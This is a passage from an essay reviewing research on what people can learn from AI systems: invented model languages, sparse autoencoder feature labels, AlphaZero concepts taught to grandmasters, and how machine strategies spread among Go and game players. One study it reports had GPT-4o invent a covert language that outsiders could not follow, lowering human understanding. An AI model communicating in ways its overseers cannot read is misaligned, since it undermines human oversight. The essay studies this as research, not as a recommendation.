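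Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, gave people a harder task with no labels. GPT-4o described one of ten made-up flags, and 15 people tried to pick it out. The model used English in one condition, was told to invent a concise language in another, and was told to invent a language that outsiders could not follow in a third. Other models attempted the same task. Neither the people nor these models saw the invented dictionary. Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

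| GPT-4o's message | People | GPT-4o as receiver | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, up to five words | 85% | 97% | 80% |
| Concise language, one word | 43% | 71% | 47% |
| Covert language, up to five words | 31% | 53% | 33% |

The messages also shrank from five words to one, so the invented vocabulary does not explain the whole fall from 85% to 43%. Still, 43% is far better than guessing, probably because many of the concise words are descriptive names. In a sample game with real flags, GPT-4o coined "Twinstar" for a flag with two green stars and "Trianglora" for one with a triangle and a sunburst. Even the covert messages contained hints. "Plo Rond Cen" stood for yellow ovals in the center of a light-blue flag, and a careful reader might infer "round" and "center" from it.

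GPT-4o was better than people at reading its own inventions, but it was also better at the English descriptions, so some of its advantage was probably skill at the game. When Carmeli and colleagues gave it the dictionary for the covert language, its score rose from 53% to 98%. People received only the signal, never the dictionary, so the experiment doesn't show how much a definition would have helped them.

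Many of these words may also not name concepts. GPT-4o's concise dictionaries averaged 10.6 entries for a set of ten images, so many of the words were more like names for particular pictures. A word that applies to only one picture never meets Cao and Yang's condition that a word be worth defining.

People can also learn such a language before they use it. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), 45 people studied artificial words for 27 combinations of shape, color and number, then played a reference game. Thirty played in pairs with each other, and 15 played with a language model. Carmeli and colleagues report that the human-model pairs developed conventions better suited to people. A language can change to fit a human partner who has to use it, but GPT-4o got no such feedback on its one-word messages.

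### Predicting a feature from its label

Several studies have tested whether people can tell from the label of a sparse autoencoder's feature when that feature will fire, meaning become active.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write better labels for features. The model generated several labels for each feature, and a second model wrote texts to match each label. The first model was then trained to imitate the labels whose texts made the feature fire most strongly. Three people read labels from this system and chose which of two texts would make the feature fire. They averaged 43.67 correct out of 50 (87%), where guessing would average 25.

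The training resembles plug-in evaluation because a label counts as good if a model can act on it. One feature had the label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but text written from that label did not activate the feature. The new label mentions the programming language Dart and lists several terms from its software library, and text written from it activated the feature strongly. A person could match texts to the new label by looking for the listed terms, without knowing what Dart is or what the terms have in common. He and colleagues also found that when they let the system choose from more candidates, its labels got better at activating features but worse at describing how the features affect what the model writes.

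In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 24 AI experts labels for 12 features of GPT-2, an early language model. For each feature, a participant wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the feature's strongest response to any of the three phrases minus its response to the near miss. This is a better test than choosing between two texts, because people have to work out for themselves what the concept includes and excludes.

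GPT-4o-mini wrote all the labels, some in ordinary English and some in a compact notation. One label in the notation is a slot for any time of day followed by the exact text "p.m." People did at least as well with the notation as with English on 9 of the 12 features. Their mistakes with the English labels show why. One feature fires on the phrase "expected to", and its English label included a note that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. A participant therefore offered, as a near miss, a sentence that mentions the phrase without anticipating anything. The feature still fired strongly, because it responds to the words themselves rather than their meaning.

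Short labels could leave out details that participants needed. Another feature fires on days of the week within sentences, but the notation gave only "days of the week". Many participants therefore wrote only "Monday", and the feature barely fired. The researchers had also picked features with accurate labels, so people would presumably do worse with an average label.

A model wrote the labels in both studies, but in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), people wrote their own. Twenty-one participants looked at five images that strongly activated a feature of a vision model, wrote down what they thought the feature detected, and then predicted how strongly it would respond to parts of other images. The task covered only two features, one for bare tree branches and one for bodies of water, but still took 25 minutes on average. People already have words for both, so the participants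 had to recognize a concept rather than learn a new one.

Time and cost also affect which inputs people see. Most earlier human studies checked labels only against the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, which can make a label look better than it is. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a way to check labels for vision models against the whole range of inputs. Choosing the most informative images and combining ratings statistically cut the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720.

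A feature can fail to fire on text that seems to fit it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a language model wrote new texts to fit various features, and the researchers kept 62 that failed to fire the intended feature. Raters compared each one with texts that do fire the feature, without knowing which kind they were judging. They called 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that do fire the feature.

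The researchers wanted to confirm that the texts were fair tests, and the result showed that they were. It also showed that people could hardly tell which texts the feature would respond to. People had formed a sensible category from what the examples had in common, but the feature covered only part of that category. Someone who learned the category perfectly would still expect most of the 62 texts to activate the feature, and would be wrong every time.

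## Teaching grandmasters concepts found inside AlphaZero

In most of those studies, people received a label or a signal and had to work out what it covered. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe how they found concepts inside the chess program AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's strongest chess players. The players studied examples of the concepts but received no names for them. The 2023 preprint gives further details of the lessons.

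### Where AlphaZero's knowledge is

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games or advice, and it learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves using a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search then explores possible continuations, returning most often to the promising ones, and records how often it has visited each one and how good it looks.

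AlphaZero's network processes a chess position layer by layer, and each layer produces a new list of numbers called activations. Layer 19 has 16,384 of them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess ideas in these activations. Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that people don't have.

The researchers chose which layers to search by running positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and counting how many independent directions each set of activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The difference was smaller in layer 23 (6,771 against 6,544) and almost zero in the layers between. The researchers took this as a sign that layers 19 and 23 might contain something absent from human play. The evidence is indirect, because the network trained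 only on AlphaZero's own games and may just represent positions from such games in finer detail.

### Finding a concept as a vector

Schut and colleagues looked for positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. A difference in their choice of move is likely to involve something AlphaZero learned late in training.

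In each position, the search supplies a line of play that AlphaZero chose and others that it rejected. If the two kinds of line looked about equally good, the researchers ignored the pair, since the choice could have been arbitrary. Otherwise they assumed that a concept lay behind the choice, and that it corresponded to a set of weights on the activations. They found the weights by solving this problem:

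minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for all t ≤ T and all j ≤ T̃

- **v** is the concept vector, with one weight for each activation in the layer.
- **z⁺(t)** is the list of activations at step t of the chosen line.
- **z⁻(t, j)** is the same for a rejected line that leaves the chosen one at step j.
- **v · z** means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The total measures how strongly the concept is present.
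- **T** is the length of the line, and **T̃**, usually T − 5, is the last step at which a rejected line may branch off.
- **‖v‖₁** is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Making it small pushes most weights to zero, which is what "sparse" means here.

At every step, the concept must be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected ones. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed this inequality. The problem is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

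A made-up layer with three activations shows how this works.

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5, 1) | (3, 2, 1) | (−1, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 6, 2) | (4, 3, 5) | (0, 3, −3) |

A vector of zeros satisfies the inequalities as written, so a solver needs another requirement, such as a minimum gap between the two totals. With a minimum gap of 1, the smallest solution is (0, ⅓, 0). It uses only the second activation, which is higher in the chosen line at both steps.

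The real network has thousands of weights, so many different vectors can satisfy the inequalities from one position. Comparing the chosen line with several rejected ones rules out some of these vectors, but one that remains may still fit the position by accident or mix several ideas. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters to the candidates.

### Teachable to a machine, and new to people

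The first filter tests whether another program can learn the concept from examples. For each vector, the researchers collected more positions, called prototypes, in which the chosen line satisfied the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could already play chess. The researchers used the latest version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

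The student was trained to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then was tested on others. Students trained on concept prototypes learned faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they performed as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

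The students that studied prototypes also did better on random positions than the comparison students did. They evidently learned something from the prototypes about good chess in general, as well as the particular concept. A person who studies the prototypes could too.

The second filter concerns novelty. The researchers took the main directions in the activations from human games, u₁ʰ, u₂ʰ and so on, and the main directions from AlphaZero's games, u₁ᵃ, u₂ᵃ and so on. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions of each kind:

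novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

The β's and γ's are the amounts of each direction that give the closest match, so each half of the formula is the error that remains. Suppose v is (3, 4), the main human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The human direction reproduces the 3, leaving an error of 4² = 16, and AlphaZero's reproduces the 4, leaving 3² = 9. The novelty score is 16 − 9 = 7, so AlphaZero's games account for the vector better, though not well. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

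The novelty score compares games, which are an imperfect record of what players know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely play it, because opponents avoid the positions that allow it or because the calculations are too risky during a game.

### The lessons

According to a 2024 post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, the players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held world championship titles. The published scores don't identify them. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept in each phase:

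1. **Before.** The player chose a move in each position and wrote down the reasoning.
2. **Teaching.** The player saw the same positions again, now with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated.
3. **After.** The player solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts.

The players worked at home, with about two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third, according to the preprint. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, and they counted a correct move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong.

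| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would be correct for 7 of 16.) Together, the players improved from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

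### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

In one published puzzle, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural move that develops White's bishop to e3 and helps control the center. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 instead. If Black then pushes a pawn to h6 to drive the bishop away, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after 9.Be3, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

The pawn makes a difference in the continuation that AlphaZero calculated:

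- **10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4.** Black castles, and the players exchange knights.
- **12.Qxd4 Ng4.** White's queen takes a pawn. Black moves a knight out of the way of a bishop, which now attacks the queen.
- **13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4.** White takes the knight and lets the queen go, then captures the bishop that took it.

White has given up a queen, which players usually value at 9 points, for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, worth 7. Schut and colleagues report that White is better in the final position because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. If the pawn were on h7, White would be lost.

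In a second, quite different puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2, a modest queen move, and in one line follows it five moves later with a pawn sacrifice on b4, directly in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed this too. After seeing the solution, the player wrote that 21.Qd2 keeps a black knight out of e4, protects f4 and puts the queen on a better square in case of b4. The player called the plan of playing b4 "not natural". The player solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterward.

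jk_182, who wrote the Lichess post, doubts that the grandmasters were missing a concept. Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. But to prefer 9.Bg5 for AlphaZero's reason, they would have to foresee the capture on g4 eight half-moves later (a half-move is one player's turn) and judge the result correctly. On this view, they failed because AlphaZero calculates better than they do.

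This is a good explanation of the first score, but not of why the second was higher. A one-hour lesson is unlikely to have made a world-class player much better at calculating. It could have shown the player which strange moves are worth calculating, and chess players might reasonably call that learning a concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that the difference between people and AlphaZero may lie in which ideas they consider relevant to a position. The player could also have learned something much simpler, that the natural move in these puzzles is usually wrong.

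### Putting the concepts into words

The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one described a solution as "something new". In the published comments, they mostly discuss particular moves. The researchers wrote the descriptions of whole concepts, and they warn that their wording may not fully capture those concepts.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 in several ways. In the preprint, they describe plans that improve one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In the journal article, they mention using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, often by placing pieces better. Under the diagrams, they add that the move prepares an unconventional long-term sacrifice.

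These descriptions are compatible, but a student might look for ways to restrict the opponent after reading the preprint's version and for a sacrifice after reading the text under the diagrams. The advice to "improve your pieces" is also already familiar to club players. Nobody tested whether either version helps people find the right move.

Schut and colleagues also tried to describe the concept by calculating how its vector relates to the vectors for known human concepts. It was positively linked to White's space advantage and to recapturing material. Both fit the puzzles, where White gains space and later wins back some of the material it gave up. But many chess plans involve space and recapture, so these links aren't enough to identify the concept.

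In a puzzle based on a different concept, most players would capture on h5 and press the attack against Black's king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers describe this concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and say that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so we don't know whether two of them would have described the same concept in the same way. The closest comparison is the forum discussion of *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, where readers looked at the two puzzles above. One reader couldn't find a common theme even after seeing the solutions, and asked whether something that can't be put into words is a concept or just a random mixture of information in the network. Another quoted the preprint's description and thought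 it too broad for a simple name. A third replied that players can act on an idea long before they can state it.

These reactions come from a few people, most of them presumably much weaker players than the grandmasters, and cover only two examples. Still, it is fair to suspect that the puzzles are a random mixture. They are grouped because they satisfy inequalities involving the same vector, and the filters don't guarantee that they share one idea, since a student network can learn a mixture of three useful habits as well as it can learn one.

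Like Hewitt and colleagues, Schut and colleagues think that a truly new concept may need a new term, but they didn't coin any. They left language out of the lessons and relied on the grandmasters to see patterns in examples, as chess players often do with puzzles. So we can't tell from the study whether a name would have helped. Even an arbitrary label like "concept 23" might have helped by marking which puzzles belonged together.

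### How much the scores show

All four players improved, but if each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would still improve one time in 16. Schut and colleagues also analyze the 13 concepts separately. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and they give a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation.

That standard error seems too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses adding up to 11 extra puzzles, the standard error would be at least 0.32, whatever the size of each gain. The average would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven. Even that figure assumes the 13 concepts gave independent results, but the results came from only four people.

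A bigger problem is that the grandmasters, unlike the student networks, were not compared with a group that studied different positions. They may have scored higher because they had practiced on a dozen puzzles of an unfamiliar kind, or because the later puzzles happened to be easier. Puzzles were randomly assigned to each phase, but with four puzzles per concept, one phase can still be much easier by chance.

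Schut and colleagues say the lesson may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They reply that top players already look for such moves and so are harder to prime than weaker players. That is plausible for the players' own games, but in the first phase one player chose the natural 9.Be3 and another solved no puzzles, so a hint of this kind could have helped.

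The test could not identify a player who relied on such a hint, because every puzzle was a genuine example of a concept. It could have included positions that resemble the examples but in which the natural move is best. A player who had merely learned to distrust natural moves would have got those wrong. The researchers could also have taught each player two concepts and tested them on four. An equal rise in scores on all four would have meant that the player had probably learned something general about AlphaZero's style or the puzzles.

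The grandmasters also weren't tested again, so we can't tell from the scores whether they still remembered the concepts a month later or whether any of the concepts ever influenced a move in a real game.

The grandmasters also only had to choose moves. They never had to sort new positions by concept, as learners would in the test that Kim and colleagues later proposed. They may have found some of AlphaZero's moves without noticing that two puzzles had anything in common. They may also have recognized the concept in some puzzles but failed to solve them because they miscalculated.

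In their abstract, Schut and colleagues call the experiment a "preliminary human study" and a "proof of concept", and they write that drawing statistical conclusions would require a larger study. They chose grandmasters because they suspected that only people at the limit of human chess knowledge could learn such ideas, and they suggest that other players might need a different kind of teaching. Later papers don't always repeat these cautions. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), for example, mentions in passing that the work found machine-specific concepts "transferable to humans".

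The study is a reasonably convincing proof of concept. The grandmasters missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves at first and about half after one lesson, without any verbal explanation. The evidence that they learned these particular concepts is much weaker.

### Work since the study

Researchers have since extended the search for concepts, but apparently nobody has repeated the lessons. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero or the players' individual answers, but the study's puzzles are public, so other researchers could give them to new players and add the missing comparison group. They could also look for new concepts in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) has already done so by comparing better and worse lines of play, much as Schut and colleagues did.

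Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used sparse concept vectors to look for six human ideas, such as control of the center, in a chess model that plays at grandmaster level without search. In the early layers, the vectors separated positions with the idea from those without it with about 80 to 85% accuracy, but by layer 15 of 18 this had usually fallen to between 50 and 65%. They conclude that the deeper layers use increasingly alien representations. Their measurements show only that human ideas become harder to detect there, which could also happen if the last layers discard whatever they don't need for choosing a move.

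Their other result is more relevant to the grandmasters' puzzles. They found vectors using ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in shuffled order. For knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge), accuracy fell from 84% to 72%. A knight outpost is the same idea in both games, so the vector partly reflected the arrangements in which outposts usually occur. Vectors for AlphaZero's new concepts might have the same problem, which would be harder to notice because nobody has an independent definition to check them against.

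*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) avoids this difficulty by requiring a definition from the start. A language model proposes a chess idea as a short program with a name and a one-sentence description. The program returns true or false for any position. The method keeps an idea if it is true more often in winning than in losing positions and doesn't largely duplicate one already kept. One model, Claude Opus 5, proposed "Opponent pieces tied to passive defence", which is true when the other side's pieces are stuck guarding against or blocking advanced pawns.

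To explain why one move is better than another, the method selects ideas that are true after the good move and false after the weaker one. Press and Golubev test the explanation on new positions, including near misses in which a player began with the good move but later lost the advantage. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" distinguished the good move from the weaker one in the original examples but failed on the near misses, because the pawn was still there after the advantage was lost. An explanation's score is its accuracy on the kind of position where it does worst.

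Simply asking the model Claude Fable 5 to explain moves gave an average score of 3.1%. The new method raised it to 29.6%, which still leaves most of the difference between good and bad moves unexplained. The method looks for ideas that predict a winning position, whether or not AlphaZero or any other engine uses them. Many of the ideas it found, such as having more material or keeping both bishops, are already standard in chess textbooks.

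Fifteen titled players compared the new method's explanations with those the models gave when simply asked, and preferred the new method's in 60% of 232 judgments. The 95% confidence interval was 48.5 to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. When two players judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed only 63% of the time. The players were judging how well the explanations read, and nobody asked them to find a move in a new position afterward. Press and Golubev mention a 2026 study by Cui, Ling and Ng that did test use, by turning engine lines into written plans and checking whether people could follow them when the opponent replied differently.

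## How machine strategies spread among people

The grandmasters learned directly from AlphaZero's lines of play, but most people will learn a machine's strategy from another person, who may have learned it from someone else. Part of the strategy can be lost each time it is passed on, and the reasons behind it are probably easier to lose than the moves.

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) followed one strategy through five generations of players to see whether it would survive. They designed a game in which the best strategy looks like a mistake and recruited 1,155 people online to play it.

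### A game that rewards early losses

In the game, players make ten moves through a network of 12 linked points and try to get the highest total. Each link is worth between −50 and +400, and players see only the links leading out of their current point. They can find links worth +200 from the start, but they must take at least three losses of 50 to reach the links worth +400.

A small made-up version needs only six points:

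- A and B have links in both directions, each worth +200.
- Links worth −50 lead from A to C, from C to D and from D to E.
- E and F have links in both directions, each worth +400.

A player who starts at A and always takes the biggest immediate reward will alternate between A and B, while one who accepts the losses will end up alternating between E and F.

| Moves made | Total from A and B | Total after accepting the losses |
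|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | −50 |
| 3 | 600 | −150 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| 7 | 1,400 | 1,450 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2,650 |

The totals after ten moves are also the most that each strategy could earn in the real experiment. Accepting the losses leaves a player 750 points behind after three moves and brings no benefit until the seventh. A player who takes one loss to see what happens finds only another loss ahead. One participant wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

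Brinkmann and colleagues randomly assigned people to 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half the populations contained only people. In the other half, three of the eight players in the first generation were computer programs. The programs had learned by trial and error on 1,000 practice networks, while the people playing alongside them had time for six. In training, the programs also settled on the short-sighted strategy before finding the better one.

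People in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew some players might be machines, but not which ones. On each of four networks, they watched the chosen player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the same network on their own. Finally, they played four new networks, and the next generation could learn from those games.

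Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. Nine of the 15 mixed populations kept the strategy to the end, and the other six lost it.

"Kept" here means only that the best player in each generation averaged more than 2,000 points, so one good player per generation was enough. A strategy can survive this way even if most people fail to learn it. Suppose that only one of eight players knows the strategy and that each player in the next generation sees five of the eight. Each newcomer then has a 5/8 chance of seeing the player who knows it. If 40% of those who see that player learn the strategy, each newcomer has a 25% chance of learning it, and the chance that all eight newcomers fail to learn it is 0.75⁸, or about 10%.

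In the second generation, people in the mixed populations scored about 405 points more than those in the human-only populations, but by the fifth generation this benefit had shrunk to 229 points.

### What people could say about the strategy

Participants also wrote down how they approached the game. Three people who didn't know which population each note came from marked the notes that mentioned accepting losses on purpose. In the mixed populations, 30 to 50% of people in each generation after the first mentioned this strategy. In the human-only populations, hardly anyone did outside the one group that had discovered it.

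Players who could state the strategy may account for nearly all of the rise in scores, so the rise doesn't show that the others, at least half of the players, were using it by rote. The gain is an average over everyone, including people who never adopted the strategy. In a computer simulation of the experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues assumed that the short-sighted strategy earns 1,400 points on average and the best one 2,200. If each person who switched gained those 800 points, an average gain of 405 would mean that 51% of people had switched, and a gain of 229 would mean 29%. These percentages are almost exactly the shares of players who could state the strategy.

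So most of the people who didn't mention the losses had probably not learned the strategy. The estimate is rough, because the simulation's figures only loosely match the experiment, and some people may have played well without being able to say how. To find out how many did, researchers would have to compare each person's score with their own note.

People can state the strategy without understanding it. One participant described taking a loss for three moves, then going between two high-scoring points. Another gave the reason, which is that three losses leave seven moves worth 400 each. The graders counted both answers as statements of the strategy.

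In a game of only six moves, the short-sighted player in the small network above wins by 1,200 to 1,050. Someone who understood why the strategy works could figure this out, while someone who knew only the recipe would take the losses and do worse. But every game in the experiment had ten moves, and Brinkmann and colleagues had discarded the roughly 9% of generated networks where always taking the loss scored less than always taking the biggest gain. So the players met new networks but had little chance to show whether they knew where the strategy stops working.

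### Three conditions for lasting transmission

Brinkmann and colleagues think a machine's discovery can change how people solve problems after the machine is gone only if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better than what they already do.

The researchers had trouble meeting the first two conditions together. In pilot experiments, people found the simple strategies without help from machines. When a strategy needed a long and exact sequence of moves, people couldn't learn it well enough to pass it on. Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold as a real case that fails the learning condition, since its success has not yet given people new intuitions about proteins.

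The simulation supports the condition about visible success. Its machine players were 1,000 times as likely as its simulated people to discover the best strategy. The machines' discovery lasted when the simulated people copied the highest scorer they could see, but adding machines made no lasting difference when they copied someone at random.

None of these conditions requires anyone to understand why a strategy works. To copy the top scorer, people only need to see the scores. This may be why machine strategies have spread so readily in games, where everyone can see who won. A pathologist who grades the tumor adipose feature, by contrast, may wait years to learn how a patient fared.

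Players in the study by Brinkmann and colleagues had to infer the thinking from the moves, but machines can also teach by giving people feedback on how they think. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) used AI to give people feedback on both their decisions and how they reached them. People made better decisions afterward, and the improvement carried over to harder problems in more complex settings.

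Brinkmann and colleagues assigned people at random, so they can be confident that the machines caused the difference between the populations. But the strategy can be stated in one sentence, and the typical participant finished the study in under 14 minutes. Go professionals have had a decade to learn machine strategies that are much harder to state, and their livelihoods depend on playing them well.

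### Move 37 and the new corner patterns

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it toward the edge. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, explains that players learn from an early age to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. According to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, AlphaGo estimated a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a person would think of the move.

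Silver says that people now consider the fifth-line shoulder hit reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. Hewitt and colleagues could still be right that people have yet to grasp the idea behind it, since players can start considering the move without knowing why it was so good in that position.

More of the machine's influence has come through joseki, the standard sequences that players learn for the corners of the board. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without any human games, rediscovered the sequences people use, then dropped some in favor of its own. Silver says that professionals now study the machine's sequences, and that these have become the norm in top-level competition.

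### Better moves and newer moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how professional play changed. They collected more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they asked KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, what it would have played. They then scored the human move:

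decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the score is 97. The novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that made the game's sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the collection, so a game that first departs from known play at move 10 scores 50.

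The quality of Go players' decisions changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. The table shows average decision quality in percentage points relative to ordinary moves before AI, adjusted for the player and the stage of the game.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
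| The first new move in a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

An improvement of 0.60 points per move adds up to about 18 points over the opening, because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. Professionals used to do worse when they tried something new, but that disadvantage has nearly disappeared.

The paper's title credits novelty with the improvement, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. Each game has only one first new move, and although that move improved more than the others, it accounts for only about 3% of the total gain over 60 moves. Novelty might still matter indirectly, if players who leave familiar sequences of moves reach positions they handle better. Shin and colleagues say that future research would have to establish whether AI made play more novel and whether that novelty improved play.

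TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who practices with AI, argues in the post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the researchers' own data suggest Go programs have had minimal effect on how well people play.

### What the analysis tools added

In an earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) found that watching AlphaGo win had taught professionals very little. They examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. Compared with the program's choice, each move reduced the player's chance of winning by about 3.5 percentage points on average.

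This gap hardly changed in the first 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, although everyone could study AlphaGo's published games. It began to shrink only after the open-source program Leela Zero came out in October 2017, followed by other programs and study tools. With these tools, players could set up any position and see which moves the program was analyzing, how it predicted the game would continue and how much worse it rated each alternative.

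The researchers conclude that people learn from a machine's reasoning and not from its actions alone. Some support comes from professionals who couldn't study with AI during their military service and didn't improve. These players are the closest thing in the record to a control group, though they presumably also had less time for Go of any kind.

Players can use the continuations to find out why a move works, and they can also use the same program to look up answers for thousands of positions that never appeared in AlphaGo's public games. Either use would shrink the gap. When the program's estimate of the chance of winning rises from 48 to 51% after a move, the player still has to work out why.

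The improvement was also limited to the first 50 moves of the game, which lasts 216 moves on average. The researchers saw no improvement between moves 51 and 140. If players had absorbed general principles, they should also have improved somewhat in the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat and players can't rely on memory. But middlegame principles may take longer to learn, and the data end less than two and a half years after the tools appeared.

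### Looking for signs of copying

In the 2023 study, Shin and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that professionals had merely memorized the program's moves. They looked at three kinds of move where memory should be little help. All three had improved since AI arrived, though memory could still have played a part in each.

| Moves examined | Why memory should not help | How it still could |
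|---|---|---|
| Moves that differ from KataGo's choice (about 60% of all moves) | The player isn't repeating the program's best move | Analysis tools show several good moves, and players can memorize the second-best |
| Moves 21 to 50 | By move 21, 99% of games differ from every earlier game | The board as a whole is new, but one corner may still follow a known sequence |
| Replies to an opponent who has just departed from KataGo's choice | The reply lies outside any memorized line of best moves | Players can also memorize how to punish common mistakes |

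The problem with the second row is serious because some of the corner sequences that AI introduced are very long. A player can be 40 moves into a game that nobody has played before and still be playing moves from memory.

Shin and colleagues claim only that memorization can't be the sole explanation, which is fair, since memory alone would be unlikely to produce gains in all three places. But players can make better moves without knowing why they are better. A more direct test would start with positions in which professionals now routinely play a move they took from AI. Researchers would then change a stone elsewhere on the board so that KataGo no longer recommends the move. Players who understood the move should stop playing it, while those who had memorized the local pattern would keep playing it.

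### Games that stay unsettled for longer

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) looks at whole positions and so covers later parts of the game. It measures how much the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. It treats a position as a network whose nodes are groups of stones and areas that neither side controls yet. KataGo predicts who will end up owning each point. The researchers add a stone in a random place and check how much the predictions for two nodes change together. They repeat this with other random stones, and link two nodes strongly if their predictions keep changing together, especially if the nodes are close to each other.

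They summarize the network by its largest eigenvalue, which they call strategic tension. Four nodes joined in two separate pairs by links of strength 1 have a tension of 1, while linking all four to one another at the same strength raises it to 3. High tension means a single move can affect many parts of the board.

Cerioli and colleagues measured tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. It stayed fairly steady until 2007, started to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since settled at a higher level than before AI. Since 2016, tension in professional games has come close to that in games Leela Zero plays against itself.

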